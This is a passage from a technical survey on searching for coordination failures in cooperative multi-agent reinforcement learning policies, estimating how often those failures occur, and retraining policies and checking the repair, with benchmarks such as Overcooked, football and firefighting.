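|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, shared network | 16.3% | 9.9% | 73.8% |
| Simple Spread, separate networks | 22.3% | 59.5% | 18.2% |
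| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared network | 10.7% | 3.8% | 85.4% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, separate networks | 6.0% | 31.2% | 62.8% |

DisQ would have skipped between 78% and 94% of these failures because it checks only the starting state. Checking for disagreement throughout the episode could catch more of them when the agents have separate networks. In Simple Spread, disagreement arose at some point in 82% of failures and 38% of other episodes for these teams. For teams with a shared network, the figures were 26% and 25%, so disagreement was almost no help in identifying failures.

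DisQ can make a search find failures less often. With three agents sharing a network in Simple Spread, adding DisQ to plain genetic search lowered the rate of failures found from 20.7% to 5.9%. Using DisQ on random states gave a rate of 3.4%, lower than random testing without it. DisQ also did worse than random testing on some partly trained teams, whose forecasts were still unreliable.

Many cooperative policies don't provide the forecasts that DisQ needs. The agents in the Overcooked unit tests, for example, learned with proximal policy optimisation, which gives probabilities for actions rather than a value for each one. Some other methods train a single value estimate for the whole team, so there are no separate estimates to compare. A human partner has no network from which to read a forecast.

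Gross and colleagues tested only teams whose members had trained together, so their results don't show whether DisQ would find clashes with unfamiliar partners. It might not, because partners can expect the same score while following incompatible plans. For example, two cooks who circle a kitchen in opposite directions might each expect 200 points but run into each other.

### Genetic search

Genetic search needs only the returns, so it works with any policy. In Gross and colleagues' version, the program generates 200 random sets of starting positions and runs one episode from each. The two sets with the lowest returns become parents. Each new set takes each coordinate at random from one of the parents, and each coordinate then has a 10% chance of being altered. The new sets replace the old ones and the cycle repeats. Each search runs 1,000 episodes, enough for five generations.

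Searching for starting positions that cause failure raised the failure rate from 5.0% to 27.2% for four agents sharing a network in Simple Spread. It had little effect in Knight Wizard Zombies, where the agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in returns. When starting positions matter this little, as they also do in Coin Collector, the search usually picks a set of positions as a parent for new ones because its single episode went badly by chance. Running several episodes from each promising start would reduce the effect of luck but leave fewer episodes for new starts.

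Breeding from the worst cases also tends to produce many versions of the same failure. A thousand failed episodes could all come from two agents colliding in one doorway. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish kinds of failure. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), which tests single agents on tasks such as parking and walking, searches for variety as well as failure. It groups failed episodes by how the agent moved and counts each group as one type. *FairTest* (2026) also measures the diversity of the failures it finds, among teams that share rewards unfairly.

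### Regret-guided search in football

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) presents MADRID, a method that searches for a varied set of situations in which another policy would do better than the tested one. The paper applies it to TiZero, a football policy that had taken 45 days to train and was the strongest available for full eleven-a-side games in a popular simulator.

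MADRID keeps an archive of starting positions for the players and the ball. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball, and has a separate copy of this grid for each of 51 reference policies. These were 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple programs that came with the simulator. At each step, the method takes a start from the archive, shifts the players and the ball slightly, and estimates TiZero's regret:

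$$\hat{R} = V(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

Here $\pi_T$ is TiZero, $\pi_R$ is the reference policy, and $V(a,b)$ is the average result for team $a$ against team $b$ from that start. A team gets 1 for scoring first, −1 for conceding first and 0 if nobody scores within 128 steps. A new start replaces the one in its cell if it has higher regret. Each cell therefore keeps the worst case found for one area of the pitch and one reference policy, so a single weakness can't displace all the others.

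TiZero did better than every reference policy from random starts, so random testing would have given no cause for concern. But in about 90% of the situations MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. A comparison method that kept the archive but drew every new start at random did worse than MADRID, which suggests that making small changes to known bad cases is a good way to find worse ones.

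Some of the weaknesses, such as shooting while sprinting, had little to do with teamwork, but others involved it directly. TiZero's players passed to teammates who were clearly offside and ignored teammates in better positions. In some situations the whole team ran back towards its own goal and left one attacker alone. The players also scored own goals from positions where a reference policy counterattacked.

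The search is slow, with a run of 5,000 steps taking about eight and a half days on one GPU and ten CPUs. It also finds only the weaknesses that some reference policy avoids, because the estimate is a lower bound on true regret. If all 51 policies defended a corner badly, MADRID would estimate no regret there. Each estimate averages only four repetitions, so a tester should rerun the archived cases before reporting their regret.

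### Searching over layouts and partners

MADRID moved players around a fixed pitch, but a similar search can change the environment itself. *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (2021) did this for Overcooked, using a program that generates kitchens that resemble human designs, that the team can solve, and that lead to differences in how the team works, such as how evenly the cooks share tasks. The aim was variety rather than failure, but a search for failures needs the same check that each kitchen is solvable.

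*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) uses a related method to test robot policies that turn images and instructions into movements. It arranges its archive by how the policy's network represents each environment, so nobody has to choose features such as the position of the ball. It looks for high failure rates instead of high regret, so it needs no reference policies, but a failure rate can't show whether another policy would have succeeded.

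To search for cooperative failures, a tester could build an archive with one row per partner and one column per range of openness, using Liu and colleagues' measure of how easily cooks block each other. With reference policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, the estimated regret for partner $p$ in layout $m$ would be

$$\hat{R}(p,m) = \max_i J(\pi_i, p, m) - J(\pi, p, m)$$

Like MADRID's estimate, this is a lower bound on the true regret, apart from sampling error. The reference policies should come from different training methods, since policies that behave alike would miss the same failures.

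The search could also change the partners themselves, as Wang, Rahman and colleagues do when they generate training partners, instead of choosing from a list. It would then have to require, as they do, that partners stay competent, or it would mostly find partners that nobody could work with.

### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

A search chooses situations because they look likely to cause failure, so the share of its episodes that fail is a very poor estimate of how often the policy will fail in use. Suppose 1% of shifts in a real kitchen start with crowded counters, and a policy fails in half of those and in 0.1% of the rest. It will fail in about 0.6% of all shifts. If half of a search's episodes start with crowded counters, the policy will fail in about 25% of all the search's episodes.

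Uesato and colleagues showed in 2018 how to correct for this when the tester knows the probability with which each situation entered the test. If $P(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in use and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test, each failure counts with weight $P(x)/Q(x)$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\, c_t$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if episode $t$ failed and 0 otherwise. In the kitchen example, a failure in a crowded kitchen has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and one in an ordinary kitchen has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Out of 1,000 test episodes, about 250 failures in crowded kitchens add up to 5, and an average of half a failure in ordinary ones adds about 1. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.6%, the correct rate.

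In this example, one failure in an ordinary kitchen counts as much as 99 in crowded ones, so a single episode there that fails or succeeds by chance noticeably changes the estimate. The estimate also leaves out all failures in any kind of situation the test never includes. DisQ's results therefore can't be weighted on their own, because DisQ never runs states where the agents agree. A tester could fix this by also running a random sample of the states DisQ rejects. Genetic search and MADRID are harder to correct because nobody knows how likely they are to reach a given start.

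Uesato and colleagues used a neural network to predict the probability that an agent would fail from each starting state. Their finished agents rarely failed, so they trained the network on failures from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. To find a failure, they drew many random starts and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, they accepted each random start with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, which gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are right.

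| | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, simulated car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Episodes to find one failure, simulated humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, car | 11,000 | 750 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the estimates in the last two were within the stated range 95% of the time. Guided testing saved far more episodes in finding a failure than in estimating how often failures occur, because a search can stop at the first failure but an estimate has to cover every kind.

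These agents acted alone, and the method relies on weaker versions of an agent failing in similar ways to the finished one. That may not hold when failures come from partners following different conventions. A half-trained cook that hasn't settled on a direction might get past an unfamiliar partner more easily than the finished cook, which always goes clockwise. A predictor trained on the early versions would then underestimate the risk from partners who go counterclockwise.

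### Reporting searched and random tests together

Uesato and colleagues recommend running random and guided tests side by side. If the random tests find several failures, the tester uses the failure rate from those tests. Otherwise, the tester uses the weighted estimate from the guided tests. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. When a search has no usable weights, the tester should report its results separately from the random ones, as a list of weaknesses.

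In an invented case, a policy has no failures in 299 random episodes, which puts the upper 95% bound on its failure rate at 1.0%. A search of 5,000 episodes then finds 400 failures, which the tester sorts into three kinds. Pooling everything would give a failure rate of 7.5%, which describes neither normal use nor any particular weakness. It is more useful to run a typical example of each kind 50 more times and to estimate from records of real use how often such a start occurs:

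| Weakness | Failures in 50 new episodes | Best reference policy's score | Share of real episodes with such a start | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner stands in front of the dishes | 48 | 180 | 0.5% | 0.48% |
| Every counter is full | 2 | 200 | 2% | 0.08% |
| Partner circles the other way in a narrow kitchen | 30 | 160 | unknown | unknown |

The reference scores show that a better policy could have avoided all three weaknesses. The two known contributions to the failure rate add up to 0.56%. A policy with that failure rate has about a 19% chance of getting through 299 random episodes without failing, so the random result is compatible with it. The third weakness might be the most important, but the tester can't tell without knowing how many real partners go the other way.

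The report should also give the number of episodes the search used, the situations it could vary and the rule for stopping. These details matter most when a search finds no failures. One of Uesato and colleagues' simpler searches replayed every start that had led to a failure during training. It found no failures for one of the humanoids, although that humanoid failed from other starts. A tester can check whether a search misses failures by first running it on an earlier version of the policy with known weaknesses. If the search misses those weaknesses, finding none in the finished policy is weak evidence of safety.

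## Retraining against the failures found, and checking the repair

Once a developer knows where a policy fails, retraining is worth trying wherever another policy scores well with the same partner and layout. If no other policy does, the developer has to change the conditions, such as the kitchen or the number of aircraft, or avoid using the policy there.

A policy that fails when equipment moves needs training in more varied layouts. If it fails in unusual situations, some training episodes can start from those situations. If it fails with difficult partners, the developer also has to decide how often each partner should appear in training and what the training should maximise.

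### Four training objectives

Let $J(\pi,p)$ be the policy's expected return with partner $p$ in a given layout, $J^*(p)$ the best response's return with that partner, and $N$ the number of partners in the training pool.

| Objective | Formula |
|---|---|
| Average return | $\max_\pi \frac{1}{N}\sum_p J(\pi,p)$ |
| Worst-case return | $\max_\pi \min_p J(\pi,p)$ |
| Worst-case regret | $\min_\pi \max_p\,[J^*(p) - J(\pi,p)]$ |
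| Return under the least favourable mixture | $\max_\pi \min_\beta \sum_p \beta(p)\,J(\pi,p)$ |

In the last formula, $\beta(p)$ is partner $p$'s share of the episodes, and the shares add up to 1.

In an invented kitchen, a cook can make soup alone, but only slowly. One partner passes onions across the counter, another carries them round it, and a third does nothing. Suppose training can produce one of three policies, and the best score with each partner is also the best response's score:

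| Policy | With the passer | With the carrier | With the idle cook | Average | Lowest | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on its partner | 200 | 160 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| Works alone | 70 | 70 | 60 | 67 | 60 | 130 |
| Adapts to its partner | 150 | 140 | 40 | 110 | 40 | 50 |

Maximising average return would produce the policy that relies on its partner. Maximising worst-case return would produce the one that works alone, and minimising worst-case regret would produce the one that adapts.

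For any finished policy, the least favourable mixture pairs it with the lowest-scoring partner in every episode. The return under that mixture therefore equals the worst-case return, as Villin and colleagues point out, and in this example it also favours working alone. The mixture makes a difference during training, because a policy that always practised with its current worst partner might improve with that one, get worse with another and then swing back. The shares in a mixture can change gradually, so the policy keeps practising with several partners.

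### How worst-case return can teach a policy to work alone

Minimax Return, one of the methods that Wang, Rahman and colleagues compared with ROTATE, trains partners to lower the team's return while the policy learns to raise it. The policy can limit its losses by depending less on such a partner.

This works well in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has everything needed to make soup. In Forced Coordination, however, a hostile partner can keep the score at zero by never passing anything, so the policy gets no reward to learn from. In the foraging game, the partner can do the same by staying away from the apples. The mean scores with the test partners fit this explanation:

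| Task | ROTATE | Minimax Return | Best of the other five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging (food collected) | 89.5% | 19.0% | 85.8% |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 107.9 | 145.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 258.6 | 186.2 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 64.6 | 75.3 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 77.9 | 111.6 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 36.3 | 103.5 |

Even in Asymmetric Advantages, Minimax Return was strongest with hand-written cooks that stick to one role and with somewhat hostile partners, and weaker with cooperative self-play partners. If a policy's lowest score rises after retraining, the developer should check that its scores with good partners haven't dropped. Counting handovers would also show whether the policy still cooperates with them.

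### ROTATE's training loop

ROTATE repeats three steps:

1. Freeze the tested policy, and train a new partner with whom it has high regret, along with a best response to that partner.
2. Add the new partner to the pool.
3. Retrain the tested policy with partners drawn evenly from the whole pool.

The new partner has to be difficult for the tested policy but not impossible for everyone. In slightly simplified notation, it trains to maximise

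$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim U}[\mathrm{CR}(s)] + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim X}[V^*(s)] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}[V^*(s)]$$

Here $X$ is the set of situations the partner reaches with the tested policy, $B$ the set it reaches with its best response, and $U$ an equal mixture of the two. $\mathrm{CR}(s)$ is the tested policy's regret from situation $s$ onwards, and $V^*(s)$ is what the partner and its best response could still earn from there. To measure $V^*$ in $X$, the program can run the tested policy for a while and then swap in the best response.

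The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ reward the partner for staying competent. Wang, Rahman and colleagues prove that, for a partner that maximises this objective, the average of $V^*$ over a mixture of $X$ and $B$ is at least

$$\frac{\Lambda}{\Lambda+2}R_{\max} + \frac{2}{\Lambda+2}R_{\min}, \qquad \Lambda = \lambda_1+\lambda_2$$

$R_{\max}$ is the highest average that any partner could reach with its best response, and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest that any partner could reach with the tested policy. If these are 200 and 0, setting both weights to 1 guarantees an average of 100, and setting both to 3 guarantees 150. Because the guarantee covers only the average, the partner could still be impossible to work with in some situations.

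In the five-step sabotage game, partners that only had to be competent from the start of an episode still chose the harmful action 21% of the time on average, even with a weight of 5. With ROTATE's objective, sufficiently high weights reduced this to zero. The difference between the two objectives mattered less in the six benchmark tasks, where requiring competence from the start narrowed the gap to ROTATE in four. In three of the kitchens, including Counter Circuit, intermediate weights gave the highest test scores, so the most cooperative partners were not always the best for training.

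ROTATE had the highest average score in the same five tasks where it had the highest minimum, so its better worst cases did not come with a lower average than the other methods had. But because these results compare ROTATE with other training methods, not the same policy before and after a repair, they don't show how many known failures a developer could expect to remove.

The pool of earlier partners seems to be important. When Wang, Rahman and colleagues trained the policy without it, test scores fell in every task except Asymmetric Advantages, probably because the policy lost its ability to work with those partners. A new policy trained from scratch on the finished pool did about as well as ROTATE's own policy in three tasks and worse in the other three. A developer could reuse a pool to train another policy, but should inspect it first, since two of 30 foraging partners had stopped doing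 anything. The loop also takes a lot of compute, because each round trains a partner and a best response from scratch.

### Changing how often each partner appears

The minimax-Bayes method of Villin and colleagues keeps the pool fixed and adjusts each partner's share of the training. All partners start with equal shares. After measuring the current policy's return with each one, the program updates the shares:

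$$\beta_{t+1}(p) = \beta_t(p) - \eta\,[J(\pi_t,p) - \bar J_t]$$

$\bar J_t$ is the plain average of the returns, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. This form holds as long as it makes no share negative. In the invented kitchen, the adaptive policy scores 150, 140 and 40, which average 110. If $\eta$ is 0.001, the shares change from a third each to about 29%, 30% and 40%, so the idle cook appears more often in the next round. Another version gives larger shares to partners with high regret.

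In their cooking experiment, Villin and colleagues compared the return-based version with training on equal shares. The figures are averages over three training runs and two kitchens:

| | Equal shares | Adjusted shares |
|---|---|---|
| Average, training partners | 209.7 | 266.9 |
| Lowest, training partners | 96.8 | 225.3 |
| Average, new partners | 151.4 | 195.7 |
| Lowest, new partners | 33.6 | 66.0 |

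The lowest score rose by about 128 points with the training partners but by only 32 with new ones. A developer who tested the repair only with the training partners would have expected four times the improvement that new partners showed.

Adjusted shares also gave a higher average with the training partners, which is surprising because training on equal shares aims directly at that average. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing shares worked like a curriculum and sped up learning. In one kitchen, the equal-shares policy still scored close to zero in its worst training condition when training ended, so some of the gain might disappear with longer training.

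In the small prisoner's dilemma, where Villin and colleagues could calculate everything exactly, robustness did lower the average score with the training partners. The policy with the highest minimum score averaged about 0.85 points less than the one trained for the highest average. With 512 new partners who behaved much like the training partners, the more robust policy averaged more, 8.34 compared with 8.07. But its training had concentrated on a partner who always defects, so it never learned how to respond to one who cooperates. In the cooking game, the researchers reserved 5% of the sampling for randomly chosen conditions, which should reduce this problem.

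The regret-based version did worse than the return-based one on most measures in the cooking game, but it still did better than equal shares. One possible reason is that its estimates of the best responses were too rough.

### Preparing for a less helpful partner

The algorithm of Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization, doesn't need a pool of partners. Each agent trains with an adversary that takes its partner's place. The adversary tries to lower the agent's return but pays a penalty for behaving differently from the real partner, so the agent maximises

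$$\min_q\left[J(\pi,q) + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the adversary, $p$ is the real partner as trained so far, and KL measures how much their action probabilities differ. A larger $\tau$ makes the penalty smaller, so the agent prepares for worse partners.

The two-player work game shows how this discourages free-riding. Both players earn 1 point if at least one of them works, but anyone who works loses 0.4 points. If the partner works 90% of the time, idling earns 0.9 on average and working earns 0.6, so an ordinary agent idles. Under the formula, working is still worth 0.6, while idling is worth 0.84 when $\tau$ is 1 but only 0.45 when $\tau$ is 5, so the more cautious agent works.

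The penalty also limits which partners the agent prepares for, because it is large when the adversary takes actions that the real partner almost never takes. The method may therefore prepare an agent better for a lazy or erratic partner than for one with an incompatible convention.

In the game of tag, the new algorithm slightly lowered performance with familiar partners but greatly reduced the drop with unfamiliar ones. In a simulated warehouse, it did no worse than the standard method with the four robots used in training, and it delivered more goods when ten robots shared the space.

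Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues also trained small language models to solve school maths problems by debating in pairs. When they paired models of different sizes, the share of problems that both answered correctly rose in all six pairings, by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. The largest gain was from 71.0% to 84.8%.

These results are averages. In the small kitchen grid, scores with new partners also varied less than under the standard method, which suggests fewer bad pairings. But the study doesn't report the lowest score with any partner, so it is weaker evidence about catastrophic failures than the ROTATE and minimax-Bayes results.

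### Preparing for a changed environment

A team can also fail because the real environment behaves differently from the simulator. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for agents that train together but act separately. In value factorisation, each agent learns a value for each of its own actions, and a rule links these to a value for the whole team. The rule must ensure that the team makes its best joint choice when every agent picks its highest-valued action.

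The robust version calculates these values for the worst environment within a set distance of the simulator. All agents must plan for the same bad case. If one cook prepared for a broken stove and another for a blocked serving area, each plan might be sensible on its own, but the two might not work together.

For one way of defining the distance, the value that the network learns to predict becomes

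$$r + \gamma(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(h',a')\right]$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ the usual discount on later rewards, and $Q(h',a')$ the team's value for joint action $a'$ after the next observations $h'$. The formula assumes that in the worst case the team earns nothing more, and $\rho$ is the weight given to that case. If the immediate reward is 0, the expected later value is 100 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the result from 99 to 89.1.

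Qu, Yeh and colleagues tested three kinds of value factorisation on simulated heating and cooling of buildings. When both climate and season differed from training, the robust version of each kind raised the average score, from 0.440 to 0.627, from 0.478 to 0.520 and from 0.654 to 0.733. The standard errors are between 0.03 and 0.07, so the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. When only the season changed, the gains were between 0.02 and 0.05.

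In StarCraft, noise was added to the enemy positions that each agent saw. Small values of $\rho$ raised the win rate, but large values lowered it by making the policy too cautious. Robust training did not always reduce performance in the original environment, and in several cases it improved performance there too.

They also prove that the team's true value is at least as high as the robust value if the test environment is within the chosen distance. They did not test unfamiliar partners. A partner with a different convention can completely change the effect of an agent's actions, so it would probably fall outside any distance small enough to be useful.

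### Training the firefighting coordinator on both scenarios

The simplest repair is to add the failing scenario to the training. Çetinkaya and colleagues did this with a coordinator that trained on Palisades and the Pyrenees at the same time. They also tried training on one scenario after the other. Every coordinator in the table trained on 150,000 fires in total:

| Training | Palisades | Pyrenees | Average of the two |
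|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades only | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.429 |
| Pyrenees only | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.480 |
| Both at once | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.495 |
| 75,000 Palisades, then 75,000 Pyrenees | 0.941 | −0.006 | 0.467 |
| 25,000 Palisades, then 125,000 Pyrenees | 0.948 | 0.015 | 0.482 |

The coordinator trained on both scenarios at once matched each specialist in its own scenario, with no loss of average score. It also did best on Salamis, which it had not trained on, scoring 0.824 against 0.785 for the Pyrenees specialist. This is encouraging, but Salamis is only one new scenario, and each coordinator comes from a single training run.

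The order of training mattered. The coordinator that trained on Palisades and then for an equal amount on the Pyrenees ended with 0.941 in Palisades, about the same as the one that had never trained there. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that it partly forgot the first scenario. A developer who retrains only on the latest failures risks the same loss, so retraining should also include the old conditions.

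Adding a scenario to the training also didn't remove every weakness. In hotter, drier and windier weather, the coordinator trained on both scenarios scored 0.380 in Palisades, down from 0.973. Most fires in the Pyrenees probably still escaped too, because the fleet is too small to contain them.

### Checking a repair

A developer can check a repair in six steps:

1. Save each failure as a regression test, with its partner, layout, starting state and failure threshold, and keep some variants of it out of the retraining.
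2. Retrain on the failed conditions together with the old ones.
3. Run the old and new policies on the regression tests and on the full table of conditions, using the same episodes for both.
4. Test the new policy with fresh partners and layouts that played no part in training or tuning.
5. Search the new policy for failures again, because its weaknesses may differ from the old policy's.
6. Repeat the retraining with different random seeds.

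Passing the regression tests proves little by itself, because a policy can memorise them. For example, the firefighting coordinator trained on a single ignition point would have passed a test with a fire from that point, although it did badly on varied fires. The tests are still worth keeping, because failing one shows that the repair didn't work or that a later version has undone it.

Testing with new partners helps to distinguish learning from memorisation. Suppose a policy fails with 10% of all possible partners, and the developer finds five of them and retrains until the policy works with all five. The retrained policy may have learned the general skill and now fail with only 1% of partners, or it may have memorised the five and still fail with about 10%. It passes the regression tests in either case. With 30 new partners drawn at random, a policy that learned the skill has a 74% chance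 of having no failures ($0.99^{30}$), while one that memorised the five has a 4% chance ($0.9^{30}$). If the developer then retrains on any of those 30, the next check needs new partners.

Comparing every condition separately is necessary because a repair can move a failure elsewhere. Here is an invented result for policy A, which scored −200 in two of its 20 conditions:

| Condition | Before retraining | After retraining |
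|---|---|---|
| Partner 2, layout 2 | −200 | 80 |
| Partner 4, layout 4 | −200 | 80 |
| Partner 3, layout 1 | 100 | −200 |
| Each of the other 17 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean | 70 | 83 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −200 | −60 |

Both summary measures improve, and the policy passes both regression tests. But anyone who works as partner 3 in layout 1 now loses 200 points instead of gaining 100. When scores are noisy, some conditions will look worse by chance, so the developer should rerun any apparent new failure on more episodes before acting on it.

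Repeated training runs show whether the method works reliably or one run was lucky. If four of five runs repair the failures without causing new ones, the 95% interval for the share of future runs that would succeed is about 28% to 99%. The developer can still release one of the four successful policies, but should test it again on fresh partners and episodes, because the run with the best scores is more likely to have been lucky in the test.
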